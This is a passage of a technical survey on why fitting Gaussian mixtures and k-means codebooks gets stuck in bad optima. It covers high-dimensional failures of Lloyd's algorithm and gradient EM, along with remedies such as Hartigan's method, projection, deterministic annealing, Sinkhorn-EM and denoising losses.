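$$L(\rho_t)-L(\pi)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho_0)}t,$$

where KL, the relative entropy, measures how concentrated π is compared with the start. It is infinite for a measure made of isolated centres, so the proof compares $\rho_t$ with a slightly smeared copy of the optimum. The resulting gap is of order $(\log t)/t$ for every data set. In two dimensions, with no two data points more than 5 apart, the bound is about 0.018 nats at t = 1,000.

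The cloud is continuous, but the N numbers $a_i$ describe it exactly, because its density is always proportional to $\exp(\sum_i a_i\varphi(X_i-y))$. Computing the updates still requires integrals over d-dimensional space. For almost every sufficiently large data set, the algorithm reaches a small gap ε in time of order $N\varepsilon^{-1}\log^{d+2}(1/\varepsilon)$. At ε = 0.01 in 16 dimensions, the logarithmic factor alone is about $10^{12}$.

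### Why the same step is empty for codebooks

The distortion can also be written as a distance between measures. If each code is weighted by the share of the data it receives, the distortion equals the squared *Wasserstein distance* between the data and the codebook, which is the lowest average squared distance needed to move the data onto the codes. This quantity is convex under averaging of measures. Without a limit on the number of codes, however, the minimum is zero and the best codebook is the data set itself, which compresses nothing and does not help in placing 256 codes.

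Fitting by likelihood avoids this because each fitted cloud has a width. For data at −a and a, the best mixture of any size has one centre when a is at most one fitted standard deviation, while the unlimited codebook has two codes for every a above zero. As the fitted variance shrinks to zero, the k-means limit, so does the largest a for which one centre is enough.

Even so, large codebooks can be easier to train under an extra constraint. *Non-asymptotic convergence bounds for Wasserstein approximation using point clouds* (Mérigot, Santambrogio and Sarrazin, 2021) studies k codes that must each represent exactly 1/k of the data. The loss is half the squared Wasserstein distance between the codes and the data, and it is not convex in the codes' positions. For data spread evenly over a unit square, the gradient is zero when the k codes are equally spaced along the horizontal midline. The squared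 distance for this arrangement never falls below 1/12 (about 0.083), however large k is, while a 10 by 10 grid of codes achieves 0.0017.

The codes on the midline are crowded, only 1/k apart. If all the codes are at least ε apart, Mérigot and colleagues prove that

$$F-\frac{C}{k\,\varepsilon^{d-1}}\le k\,\|\nabla F\|^2,$$

where C depends on the dimension and the size of the region. The gradient therefore cannot vanish while F is larger than the second term. In the square, that term is $C/\sqrt k$ for a grid but stays at C for the midline. From a well-spread start, one step of the equal-share version of Lloyd's algorithm already brings the squared distance down to order $k^{-1/d}$.

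The constant in this one-step bound is about 56 for the unit square, so with evenly spread data and codes that start on a grid, the bound guarantees a lower error than a single code at the centre only when k exceeds about 114,000. The paper's experiments did much better than the bound. For a bell-shaped density on the square, the error after one step fell roughly as $k^{-0.95}$ as the number of random starting points k rose from 400 to 2,500.

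Under the equal-share rule, a cluster with a third of the data must occupy a third of the codes' total capacity, so a large codebook can't put most of its codes in one cluster and leave the others with one code each. The theorem does not cover ordinary codebooks, which have no such rule.

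## What does high dimension change?

The well-known argument that high dimension makes non-convex losses easier to minimise does not apply to mixtures and codebooks. That argument relies on almost all bad zero-gradient points being saddles, which gradient descent escapes. High dimension also creates new problems, because Lloyd's algorithm can stop at almost any partition of the data and gradient EM can lose all but one of its centres. Projecting the data onto a few well-chosen directions largely removes both problems.

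### Why the saddle argument does not carry over

Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, argue that in high dimension, points of zero gradient with high loss are usually saddles rather than local minima. At a point of zero gradient, the loss can curve up or down in each direction, and at a minimum it curves up in all of them. If the signs were independent coin tosses, a point with 100 directions would be a minimum about once in $10^{30}$ cases. For random Gaussian functions, results from statistical physics show that zero-gradient points with values far above the global minimum are almost always saddles, and that local minima almost always have values close to the global minimum. Dauphin and colleagues tested the prediction on a small neural network trained on shrunken images, and found that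 zero-gradient points with higher loss had more directions in which the loss curved down.

A mixture loss is not a random function, and extra dimensions need not add any downward direction. Take a bad local minimum on a line, such as the three-component example of Jin and colleagues, and append coordinates that contain only standard Gaussian noise. Let $a$ be the centres' positions on the line and $b$ their positions in the new coordinates. Up to a constant, the population loss is the relative entropy between the data distribution and the fitted mixture, which cannot increase when one ignores some of the coordinates. Therefore

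$$L(a,b)\;\ge\;L(a,0).$$

Neither moving centres into the new coordinates nor making small moves along the line lowers the loss, however far the centres move into the new coordinates. The centres are therefore still at a local minimum in a thousand dimensions. The gap to the global minimum is also unchanged, and it can be arbitrarily large. The rectangle's bad partition also persists if every data point is zero in the new coordinates.

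### When almost every partition is a fixed point

On a finite sample, high dimension can create bad minima. Lederman, Silva-Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *The Catastrophic Failure of the k-Means Algorithm in High Dimensions*, study N points from two round Gaussian clusters with noise variance σ² in each coordinate. The coordinates of the two true means are also random, with variance τ². If σ² exceeds Nτ² and the dimension d is much larger than N³, then with high probability every partition into two clusters, except very unbalanced ones, is a fixed point of Lloyd's algorithm, so the algorithm returns whichever of these partitions it starts from.

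Exact ties have probability zero in such data, so each of these fixed points is also a local minimum of the distortion. Forty points can be split into two clusters in about 550 billion ways, and in a high enough dimension nearly all of these splits are local minima.

This happens because each point pulls its own centroid toward itself. Suppose two clusters of ten points each are correct except for one misplaced point. The centroid of its current cluster contains a tenth of the point's own noise. Subtracting that centroid from the point leaves nine tenths of this noise and a tenth of the noise of each of the other nine points, so the variance is 0.81σ² + 0.09σ² = 0.9σ² per dimension. The other centroid averages ten points whose noise is independent of the misplaced point's, so subtracting it gives a variance of σ² + 0.1σ² = 1.1σ² per dimension.

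The true means pull the other way. Nine tenths of the difference between them separates the misplaced point from its current centroid, which adds 0.81 × 2τ² = 1.62τ². The expected squared distances per dimension are

$$\text{own centroid: }0.9\sigma^2+1.62\tau^2,\qquad\text{other centroid: }1.1\sigma^2.$$

Once σ² exceeds 8.1τ², the point is on average closer to the wrong centroid, so it stays in the wrong cluster. For clusters of c points, the threshold is $\tau^2(c-1)^2/c$, or roughly cτ², so larger clusters tolerate more noise.

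With σ² = 10τ² and d = 10,000, the difference of 0.38τ² per dimension adds up to 3,800τ², about three times its standard deviation, so the misplaced point stays where it is about 99.9 per cent of the time. Yet the true means are about 45 standard deviations apart. *Computation-information gap in high-dimensional clustering* (Even, Giraud and Verzelen, 2024) cites a result that a separation of about 15 standard deviations is enough to recover two clusters perfectly from 20 points in this dimension.

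One misplaced point is the easiest error to repair. If each cluster of ten contains five points from each component, the true means contribute equally to both distances, so only the noise terms differ. These make the current cluster closer at any noise level.

Lederman and colleagues cover all partitions at once by adding up the probabilities that a point moves. For each point in a given partition, this probability is at most $\rho^{d/4}$, where ρ is below 1 by an amount of order 1/N². There are at most $2^N$ partitions, each with N points, so the sum is negligible once d is far above N³. They describe the bound as conservative. In their simulations, Lloyd's algorithm in high dimensions stopped after one iteration on average.

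*An Observation on Lloyd's k-Means Algorithm in High Dimensions* (Silva-Sánchez and Lederman, 2025) points out that extra dimensions can make the algorithm perform worse, even though each one gives more information about which points belong together.

This failure barely increases the distortion. In the example with σ² = 10τ², the evenly mixed partition is useless as a clustering, but its distortion is only about 6 per cent higher than that of the true partition, so it is nearly as good as a codebook.

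### Hartigan's correction

*Hartigan's algorithm*, from 1975, removes the bias by moving one point at a time. It uses the single-point test described earlier, which multiplies the squared distance to the point's own centroid by c/(c − 1) and the squared distance to the other centroid by c/(c + 1), where c is the size of the cluster in question. For clusters of ten, the expected values become

$$\tfrac{10}{9}\left(0.9\sigma^2+1.62\tau^2\right)=\sigma^2+1.8\tau^2,\qquad \tfrac{10}{11}\left(1.1\sigma^2\right)=\sigma^2.$$

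The noise cancels exactly, leaving only the difference between the true means. With the same numbers as before, the margin in favour of moving the misplaced point to the correct cluster is now 18,000τ², about 15 standard deviations. Even in the evenly mixed partition, the margin in favour of moving is 0.1τ² per dimension.

Lederman and colleagues prove that if N and the noise level are fixed and the dimension d is high enough, then with high probability Hartigan's algorithm has no incorrect fixed points, so it finds the right clusters from essentially any start. For two clusters of equal size, their detailed bound requires d to be far above $N^3(\sigma/\tau)^4$, though their informal summary gives the weaker threshold $N(\sigma/\tau)^4$.

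Hartigan's method has a much smaller advantage over Lloyd's on ordinary data than on the high-dimensional News20 data described earlier. *An effective variant of the Hartigan k-means algorithm* (2026) cites a comparison by Telgarsky and Vattani in which the improvement was roughly 5 to 10 per cent on average.

Lederman and colleagues also compared both algorithms with three alternatives:

- *spectral clustering*, which uses eigenvectors of a matrix of similarities between points;
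- a *semidefinite relaxation*, which replaces the search over partitions with a convex problem over N × N matrices;
- *principal component analysis* (PCA), which projects the data onto the directions of greatest variance, followed by Lloyd's algorithm.

On synthetic mixtures with 2, 5 and 10 clusters and 20 points per cluster, Hartigan's algorithm and spectral clustering were the most accurate overall. The semidefinite method did well with two clusters but lost accuracy at high noise with more than two. Lloyd's algorithm did worst in high dimensions with high noise, even with k-means++ starts, but PCA improved it substantially.

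On real data, they ran every method except the deterministic semidefinite one from 500 starts and kept the solution with the lowest loss. The table gives its agreement with the true labels, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation:

| Data | N | d | Clusters | Lloyd | Hartigan | Semidefinite | Spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face photographs | 400 | 4,096 | 40 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
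| Newsgroup posts | 200 | 5,000 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Newsgroup posts | 500 | 5,000 | 5 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Newsgroup posts | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Hartigan's algorithm also reached the lowest k-means loss on all four data sets. With two newsgroup topics, its loss was only 0.13 per cent below that of Lloyd's algorithm, but its agreement with the labels was twice as high. The results show that Lloyd's algorithm is less accurate than other methods on some realistic data. They don't prove that self-influence is the cause, because the data are not Gaussian and their dimensions are far below what the theorems require.

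EM appears to get trapped near its start in the same way, according to Lederman and colleagues, who leave the analysis to later work.

### Gradient EM with unlimited data

With unlimited data, a single point has no effect on its centroid, so self-influence disappears, but gradient EM still has trouble in high dimensions. The global guarantee for surplus centres described earlier requires a separation that grows like $\sqrt d$. *Is √d Separation Necessary for Gradient EM to Learn Gaussian Mixtures* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves that this growth rate is nearly unavoidable.

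One analysis studies the population loss with k centres that start on random data points. Each step updates the weights by EM and moves the centres by a small gradient step of size s. For any ε between 0 and 0.01 and a large enough dimension d, there is a mixture whose means are all $d^{0.5-\epsilon}$ apart on which, with probability at least 1 − 1/m, the loss stays at least $(1-\pi_1)^2/3$ above its minimum for $e^{d/100}/s$ steps, where $\pi_1$ is the largest component weight. If the means are at least $10\sqrt d$ apart, the same method brings the excess loss below $e^{-d/200}$ in a number of steps proportional to d/s.

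The failure comes from starting the centres at random data points. Each such point lies about $\sqrt d$ from its component's mean, almost entirely in directions perpendicular to the flat subspace that contains the true means. Let $r_i$ be the distance of centre i from this subspace. The squared distance from centre i to the mean of the component it started on is then about $r_i^2$, and to any other mean it is about $r_i^2+\Delta^2$, where Δ is the separation between means. The centre closest to a component's mean gets nearly all the responsibility for that component's data.

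At the start of training, one centre gets nearly all the responsibility for each component. Responsibilities depend on $e^{-r^2/2}$, where $r$ is the distance from a data point to a centre. If two centres on the same component are both about 100 from a point, and one is 0.1 closer, it gets about 20,000 times as much responsibility.

These leading centres then move toward their means at a speed proportional to their components' weights. After n steps, $r_i$ is about $\sqrt d\,e^{-\pi_i ns}$, so the centre on the heaviest component, centre 1, pulls ahead. If at some point

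$$r_1^2+\Delta^2<r_j^2,$$

centre 1 is closer to component j's data than component j's own centre, and takes the data over. This cannot happen if Δ is well above $\sqrt d$, because $r_j$ starts at about $\sqrt d$ and shrinks. If Δ is much smaller than $\sqrt d$, centre 1 takes over every component.

The other centres then have exponentially small weights and gradients, so they stay about $\sqrt d$ away from the means. Centre 1 settles near the average of the true means. The surplus centres don't help, because they are stuck on a plateau like the one described earlier for centres far from the data.

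For two components with weights 0.7 and 0.3, this rough calculation predicts a takeover when Δ is below about $0.55\sqrt d$. The experiments by Zhang and colleagues used these weights, ten centres and three random starts per setting, and fit the prediction:

| Dimension d | Separation Δ | 0.55√d | Result in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 1.7 | Centres approach both means |
| 500 | 6 | 12 | One centre takes nearly all the weight |
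| 1,000,000 | 501 | 550 | One centre takes nearly all the weight |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 550 | Centres approach both means |

In the 500-dimensional case, a single centre at the overall mean has a loss about 3.2 nats above the minimum.

The theorems apply only to enormous dimensions. Even if an unspecified constant in the proof were 1, the negative result with ε = 0.01 would need d to be at least $10^{200}$, and the positive result has a similar requirement. Both assume at least three components, one heavier than all the others. Zhang and colleagues expect that the threshold may differ when the weights are equal. The proofs cover only the update that combines EM for the weights with gradient steps for the centres. Full EM remains open, as does the case where k is comparable to d or larger. The negative result concerns only the exponent of d, so it does not exclude a threshold such as $\sqrt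 d/\log d$.

### Why projecting first helps

In both failures, noise from thousands of irrelevant directions overwhelms a difference that lies in only a few. For a mixture of round Gaussians with variance 1, the average squared coordinate of the data along a unit direction v is

$$\mathbb E\left[(v^\top X)^2\right]=1+\sum_j\pi_j\,(v^\top\mu_j^*)^2,$$

where $\pi_j$ and $\mu_j^*$ are the true weights and means. It is exactly 1 in directions perpendicular to all the means and larger in some direction wherever the means extend. The m directions with the largest values therefore span a subspace that contains every mean, and one can find them from a singular value decomposition of the data without knowing the means.

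Projecting onto this subspace keeps the distances between the means and reduces the typical length of the noise from $\sqrt d$ to $\sqrt m$. In the 500-dimensional experiment, a starting centre would be about 1.4 from its mean instead of 22, and the means would still be 6 apart. In the example with clusters of ten, Lloyd's bias of 0.2σ² per dimension would add up over 2 dimensions instead of 10,000, and the full difference between the means would remain. A random projection doesn't help in this way because it shrinks the distances between the means along with the noise.

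In practice the subspace must be estimated from the sample. *Model Selection and Parameter Estimation for Multidimensional Gaussian Mixture Models* (2026) bounds the resulting error and shows that the projection reduces accuracy only slightly when the sample is large. Even a small sample can be enough. PCA depends on the eigenvectors of the matrix of inner products between data points. Each point's noise adds about σ²d to its diagonal entry, and adding the same amount to every diagonal entry leaves the eigenvectors unchanged.

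*Optimality of Spectral Clustering in the Gaussian Mixture Model* (2019) proves that projection followed by k-means achieves the best possible error rate for round Gaussians. But the k-means step still has to find a good solution, and projection does not remove every bad optimum. Those found by Jin and colleagues exist even in one dimension.

### The gap to specialised algorithms

Other algorithms need far less separation than gradient EM from a random start. The last column of the table ignores constants, which the theorems often leave unspecified:

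| Method | Separation, in standard deviations | For m = 100, d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for any method with polynomially many samples | √(log m) | 2.1 |
| Specialised moment algorithms | √(log m), or slightly more | 2.1 or slightly more |
| Comparing distances after projection | $m^{1/4}$ | 3.2 |
| Two-round EM with pruning | $d^{1/4}$ | 10 |
| Gradient EM from random data points | √d | 100 |

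The lower limit comes from *On Learning Mixtures of Well-Separated Gaussians*, which constructs mixtures with clearly different means but almost identical densities. When the separation is far below $\sqrt{\log m}$, no polynomial number of samples is enough to tell them apart.

The fourth root in the third row comes from random variation in distances. After projection, the squared distance between two points from the same component is about 2m, with fluctuations of order $\sqrt m$. Two points from different components are noticeably farther apart only if Δ² exceeds these fluctuations, so Δ must exceed about $m^{1/4}$.

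Li and Liu (2021), in *Clustering Mixtures with Almost Optimal Separation in Polynomial Time*, get below this separation by using averages of products of many coordinates. They take the difference between two data points, divided by √2, which has mean zero if the points share a component and a mean of length at least Δ/√2 otherwise. Distinguishing these cases at small separation requires products of about log m/log log m coordinates. With d = 10,000, there are $10^{12}$ products of just three coordinates, so their algorithm builds a projection onto the few useful combinations step by step, without writing out the full list. It works in polynomial time at a separation of $(\log m)^{1/2+c}$ for any fixed c > 0.

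Diakonikolas and Kane (2024), in *Implicit High-Order Moment Tensor Estimation and Learning Latent Variable Models*, remove the extra c for a fixed target accuracy if the largest distance between means is comparable to the smallest. They expect an argument from Li and Liu's paper can remove this condition too.

These thresholds apply when there are many more samples than dimensions. When d is at least N, Even and colleagues prove that every method needs a squared separation that grows at least like $\sqrt{dm\log m/N}$. The known fast algorithms need about the smaller of $\sqrt{dm^2/N}$ and $\sqrt{d\log N}$. Even and colleagues give evidence that no fast algorithm can do much better. For two clusters, there is no such gap between the lower bound and what fast algorithms need.

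Kwon and Caramanis proved that EM converges at a separation of order $\sqrt{\log m}$, near the lower limit, if it starts close enough to the true means. So gradient EM's need for a large separation in high dimensions comes from the random start, in the early steps before each component has a centre nearby.

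## Can annealing or a different loss avoid the bad optima?

Restarts, better starts and swaps keep the same loss, but three other methods change it for part or all of training. *Deterministic annealing* starts with very wide fitted clouds and narrows them gradually. *Sinkhorn-EM* assigns each centre its known share of the data. *Denoising* adds noise to the data and trains the centres to predict that noise.

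| Method | What it changes | What one has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic annealing | The path: training passes through a series of losses that ends with the original one, and the start hardly matters | The variance at which to stop |
| Sinkhorn-EM | The loss surface | The component weights |
| Denoising | The loss surface, and the path if the noise level changes during training | The covariance and, for three or more components, a start near the true means |

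### Narrowing the clouds in stages

Kenneth Rose developed deterministic annealing for clustering in the thesis *Deterministic annealing, clustering, and optimization* (1991) and reviewed it in *Deterministic Annealing for Clustering, Compression, Classification, Regression, and Related Optimization Problems* (1998). The name comes from metallurgy, where slow cooling lets a material settle into a low-energy state. The method minimises the distortion minus a temperature T times the entropy, or randomness, of the assignments. For fixed centres, the best assignments are the responsibilities of a Gaussian mixture with variance τ² = T/2, so lowering T narrows the Gaussians.

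When τ² is very large, every data point is shared almost equally among the centres, and the loss has a single minimum with all the centres at the mean of the data. Annealing lowers τ² a little, runs EM from the previous solution, and repeats. By the curvature rule for merged centres, the centres separate once τ² falls below the largest variance of the data in any direction. Rose proves that every later split follows the same rule, using the variance of the group's data weighted by responsibility. *Cascade of Phase Transitions for Multi-Scale Clustering* (2020) uses the rule to predict when each subgroup will split.

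Centres in exactly the same place would never separate, so the algorithm keeps a pair at each position and nudges the two apart. It also fits the weights, because otherwise the result depends on how many centres happen to go to each side of a split. Annealing stops at τ² = 1 for a mixture with unit variance, but for a codebook it continues to τ² = 0, where the update becomes Lloyd's algorithm.

Take the three equal clusters at −2, 0 and 2 with half-width 0.1, and allow up to three centres. The data have a variance of 2.67, so the first split comes there. It produces two centres at −b and b, which share the middle cluster equally. Ignoring the small width of the clusters, b satisfies

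$$b=\tfrac43\tanh\left(\frac{2b}{\tau^2}\right).$$

The data belonging to the right-hand centre have a weighted variance of 2.67 − b². This equals τ² at about 0.91, and a third centre then breaks away and takes the middle cluster:

| Fitted variance τ² | Centres |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.03 and 1.03 |
| 1 | −1.32 and 1.32 |
| 0.9 | −1.62, 0 and 1.62 |
| Close to 0 | −2, 0 and 2 |

Annealing therefore avoids the bad solution with two centres on the left cluster. That cluster has a variance of only 0.003, so no centre splits inside it until long after the other clusters have separated.

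The method also solves the three-component example of Jin and colleagues. The means are at −3, 3 and 30, so the first split separates the distant component from the pair. The pair splits next because its variance is 10. Random starts almost always fail on their nested mixture, but annealing suits it particularly well because the direction of largest variance at each stage separates the two halves.

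### How the path can miss the best solution

Even in the three-cluster example, annealing doesn't follow the global optimum throughout. The optimality test from the convex formulation shows that adding a centre at 0 would lower the loss once τ² falls below about 1.07. But the two existing centres remain a local minimum until τ² reaches 0.91, so between these values the algorithm tracks the wrong solution. It recovers only because that solution becomes unstable below 0.91.

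In *Deterministic Annealing Variant of the EM Algorithm*, Ueda and Nakano state that the method assumes the new global optimum is close to the old one after each temperature change. They don't prove this assumption, and simple data can violate it.

Suppose the data lie on two horizontal lines, at heights −1 and 1, and the horizontal positions on each line follow a Gaussian with variance 1.2. One centre on each line gives a distortion of 1.2. But the horizontal variance is larger than the vertical variance, which is 1, so the two centres separate horizontally when τ² falls below 1.2, each covering half of each line. At any τ², tilting this split lowers the loss only if the vertical variance is larger than the horizontal variance. The horizontal split therefore remains a local minimum as τ² falls to zero, and annealing ends with a distortion of 1.44, 20 per cent too high.

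Restarting the annealing doesn't help, because every run follows the same path. In *Multi-thread search with deterministic annealing EM algorithm*, Takada and Nakano (2002) attribute the lack of a guarantee of reaching the global optimum to this single path, and investigate following several paths at once.

The published comparisons are small but favour annealing. Ueda and Nakano drew 100 points from components centred at −2 and 2, with known weights of 0.3 and 0.7. From two starts, EM got the centres the wrong way round, with the lighter one near 2 and the heavier one near −1.7. Annealing put them at −2.02 and 1.88 from both starts, but took 43 iterations where EM took 12 and 19. Annealing works here because the data are skewed towards the lighter component, and only the correct order reproduces that skew when the merged centres begin to separate.

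Rose compared annealing with 25 runs of Lloyd's algorithm on a mixture of six Gaussians. Annealing reached a distortion of 5.7. The best run of Lloyd's algorithm reached 6.4, and 80 per cent of the runs ended at 12.5. On nine overlapping Gaussians, annealing reached 32.9, and repeated runs of Lloyd's algorithm ended between 33.5 and 40.3. The comparison predates k-means++ by nine years, and its runs of Lloyd's algorithm started from random data points, so annealing's advantage is probably smaller against Lloyd's algorithm with a modern initialization.

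Annealing does not help every training method either. In *Fitting large mixture models using stochastic component selection* (2021), it led to better optima for EM and two of its stochastic variants, helped a third variant slightly, and had no apparent effect on two others.

### Giving every centre its share

Ordinary EM divides each data point among the centres independently of the other points, so a centre's average responsibility can differ greatly from its weight. In the bad optimum of Jin and colleagues, with components at −3, 3 and 30 and centres at 0, 30 and 30, the average responsibilities are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, although every centre has weight 1/3.

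Sinkhorn-EM does not allow such a mismatch. It gives each centre an adjustable factor $a_j$ and computes

$$r_j(x)=\frac{a_j\exp(-\tfrac12\|x-\mu_j\|^2)}{\sum_\ell a_\ell\exp(-\tfrac12\|x-\mu_\ell\|^2)},\qquad\text{with the factors chosen so that}\quad \mathbb E[r_j(X)]=\pi_j,$$

where $\pi_j$ is the known weight. Finding the factors is a convex problem, which Sinkhorn's algorithm solves by repeated rescaling. Each centre then moves to its weighted mean, as in EM.

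*Sinkhorn EM* (Mena, Nejatbakhsh and colleagues, 2020) gave early evidence that this version of EM gets stuck less often, and *On model-based clustering with entropic optimal transport* (Mena, 2026) develops the theory. The algorithm minimises a different loss, the regularised cost of transporting the data to the centres when each centre must receive a fixed amount. This loss is never below the negative log-likelihood and equals it at the true mixture, so with unlimited data both have the same global minimum.

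The new loss has no plateau far from the data. Its gradient for centre j is $\pi_j(\mu_j-T_j)$, where $T_j$ is again the weighted mean. A distant centre keeps its full weight $\pi_j$, so it moves back at a reasonable speed.

Suppose the centres in the trap start at 0, 29.9 and 30.1, with unlimited data. EM leaves them almost where they are, whereas one step of Sinkhorn-EM moves them to −3.0, 4.7 and 28.3, close to the true means. Under the constraint, the centre at 0 can keep only a third of the data, and it keeps the leftmost third, which is the component at −3. The other two centres must split the remaining data equally, and the one slightly further left receives about 94 per cent of the component at 3. If these two centres had started at exactly the same point, both would have moved to 16.5 and stayed there, at a saddle point.

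### What the constraint rules out

For equally weighted components, Mena proves that many-fit-one arrangements usually cannot be points of zero gradient. Adding up the zero-gradient equations shows that the sum of the centres must equal the sum of the true means. In the trap, the centres add up to 60 but the true means add up to 30.

The theorem itself concerns components along a line. Suppose that q components lie at one end, a gap of Δ standard deviations from the rest, and that c centres, more than q, lie within γΔ of them. These centres cannot be part of a zero-gradient point if γ is less than 1 − q/c and

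$$\Delta\;\ge\;\frac{m}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\left((1-\gamma)c-q\right)}.$$

With three components, two centres close to an end component and γ = 1/4, the gap has to be only 2.4 standard deviations. With 50 components, it has to be 40 standard deviations. These requirements are far milder than those in the theorems about likelihood optima, but they exclude only one kind of bad solution. In higher dimensions, the theorem applies along any direction in which such a gap exists. The condition in a corollary for three components in the plane isn't fully supported by its proof, because the proof uses a gap of 5 standard deviations where the theorem, with the same values, requires about 12.

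Other bad optima remain. In the four-point rectangle, the solution with one centre at the top and one at the bottom already satisfies the constraint, because each centre is assigned exactly half the data. If the fitted variance is small, Sinkhorn-EM stays there just as EM does. Mena acknowledges that the new loss may have many bad optima and that nobody has yet classified them.

Mena returns to the earlier example of two components at θ and −θ, with known weights, which shows both the benefit and the limits of the new loss when the weights are unequal. For every θ, the new loss is free of bad zero-gradient points over a strictly larger range of weights than the likelihood loss is. If the heavier centre starts on the correct side, Sinkhorn-EM converges to the truth, and the error shrinks at least as fast as multiplying it by $\exp(-\min(\theta_0,\theta)^2/2)$ at each step, where $\theta_0$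 is the starting value. When $\theta_0$ and θ are both 1, this factor is 0.61.

If the heavier centre starts on the wrong side, the outcome depends on the separation. For weights of 0.7 and 0.3, solving the update equations numerically gives:

| True means | Heavier centre starts at | EM ends at | Sinkhorn-EM ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | −1 | −0.89 | 1 |
| 4 and −4 | −4 | −4 | −1.25 |

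In the first row, Sinkhorn-EM crosses zero after about eight steps and finds the correct solution. In the second row, it also gets stuck, and its centres are further from the true means than EM's. Sinkhorn-EM has to assign 70 per cent of the data to the heavier centre, but the left component contains only 30 per cent, so that centre also takes in much of the right component.

### When the weights are wrong

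The same effect makes Sinkhorn-EM sensitive to wrong weights. Suppose the true components are at −4 and 4 with weights 0.3 and 0.7, but both algorithms assume equal weights and let the two centres move freely. EM still finds the means almost exactly, because the components are far enough apart that the assumed weights barely affect how it assigns the data. Sinkhorn-EM must give each centre half the data, so its centres end up at about −1.26 and 4.46. This is the global optimum of its loss, so better optimisation would not help.

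One can also estimate the weights by alternating between Sinkhorn-EM and a gradient-based update of their values. The loss is convex in the weights when the centres are fixed. In Mena's experiments, this alternating method worked better than EM when the true weights were nearly equal, but not when they were very unequal.

Mena compared Sinkhorn-EM with EM on mixtures of 10 to 40 components with known, equal weights, using five k-means++ starts per data set. For ten components, keeping the best of the five runs removed the difference between them. With more components, Sinkhorn-EM found clearly better centres, though its errors also grew. It also did better on simulated data built from the measured positions and colours of 35 neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, where EM typically merged two neighbouring cells.

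These comparisons gave both algorithms five starts, but Sinkhorn-EM is typically 10 to 100 times slower, so EM could have used 50 to 500 starts in the same time. The extra starts might close much of the gap for moderate numbers of components, but probably not for 50 or more, where restarts rarely fix every error.

Mena's results about zero-gradient points assume unlimited data. *Statistical Rates for Entropic Optimal Transport in the Discrete to SubGaussian Regime* (2026) studies the finite-sample case for two components with known covariance.

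### Learning the centres by removing noise

Diffusion models, such as the denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), learn to remove noise from data. In *Learning Mixtures of Gaussians Using the DDPM Objective*, Shah, Chen and Klivans (2023) asked whether gradient descent on this task can recover the centres of a mixture.

A clean data point $x_0$ and standard Gaussian noise z are combined into

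$$x_t=e^{-t}x_0+\sqrt{1-e^{-2t}}\,z,$$

so a larger t means more noise. If the clean data come from equally weighted unit-variance Gaussians with means $\mu_j^*$, the noisy data come from the same kind of mixture with its means shrunk to $e^{-t}\mu_j^*$. The best estimate of the clean point, given a noisy point x, is

$$\mathbb E[x_0\mid x_t=x]=e^{-t}x+\left(1-e^{-2t}\right)\sum_j r_j(x)\,\mu_j^*,$$

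where the responsibilities use the shrunken means. At high noise the first term almost vanishes, and the ideal denoiser returns a responsibility-weighted average of the true means.

Shah and colleagues train a small network of this form, with fitted centres in place of the true ones. They use gradient descent to minimise the squared error in its noise predictions. This loss differs from the likelihood loss but is still non-convex, because the responsibilities depend on the centres.

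The noise in denoising plays a similar role to the temperature in annealing, but it blurs the data as well as the fitted clouds. The true means therefore remain a global optimum at every noise level, and high noise only makes the loss flatter around them. Annealing widens only the fitted clouds, so at a high temperature the best centres all coincide.

### Two components: first the direction, then the distance

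For two equal components at μ* and −μ*, the algorithm uses two noise levels. The first is high, with t of order log d. Write $\mu_t$ and $\mu_t^*$ for the fitted and true means after shrinking. A gradient step of size η is then approximately

$$\mu_t\;\leftarrow\;\left[(1-\eta r)I+2\eta\,\mu_t^*\mu_t^{*\top}\right]\mu_t,$$

where r is a number that depends on the length of $\mu_t$. The part of $\mu_t$ that points along the true direction grows relative to everything else. This is *power iteration*, a standard way to find the leading eigenvector of a matrix by multiplying by it repeatedly. It works from a random start because such a start nearly always has some component in the right direction.

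Progress can be slow. Suppose that d = 100, the true mean has length 3, the noise shrinks it a hundredfold, and η = 1. The part of the estimate in the right direction then grows by about 0.18 per cent per step relative to the rest. At a random start, this part is about a tenth of the estimate's length, so the two parts become equal after roughly 1,300 steps.

High noise gives the direction well but the length poorly, so the second stage uses a low noise level. There the step is approximately

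$$\mu_t\;\leftarrow\;(1-\eta)\,\mu_t+\eta\,\mathrm{EM}(\mu_t),$$

where EM(μ) is the position after a full EM update. The approximation has an error term, but Shah and colleagues prove that it is small enough for the distance to the true mean to keep shrinking by a constant factor.

This proof requires the length of μ* to exceed some constant. The time and number of samples are polynomial in d and grow as 1/ε², where ε is the target error. For components closer together than this, down to a distance of one over a polynomial in d, the algorithm stays at high noise and caps the centre's length at an estimate of the true length, computed from the average squared length of the data. The required number of samples then grows as 1/ε⁸.

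The theorem is useful because it explains why gradient descent succeeds on a loss that people use in practice. It doesn't establish a better way to fit two-component mixtures, since EM already had comparable guarantees for them.

### Three or more components need a good start

With three components, high noise no longer gives enough information to locate the means. When the shrunken means are small, the denoiser depends mainly on their average and covariance. For centres at −2, 0 and 2, the average is 0 and the squares add up to 8. The same is true, up to rounding, of −1.15, −1.15 and 2.31, although two of these centres coincide. Power iteration can find the directions in which the means spread out, but not where they lie along those directions. Only much smaller terms in the loss distinguish the two arrangements.

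At low noise, the bad optimum with centres at 0, 30 and 30 returns, because the gradient of the denoising error does not move the two centres at 30.

Shah and colleagues therefore assume a good start when there are m components, all with equal weight and identity covariance. The true means must be at least $C\sqrt{\log\min(m,d)}$ apart, for a large enough constant C, and each centre must start close to its own true mean, within a small multiple of the same quantity. At low noise, gradient descent on the denoising loss then behaves like gradient EM and converges, with time and samples polynomial in d and 1/ε.

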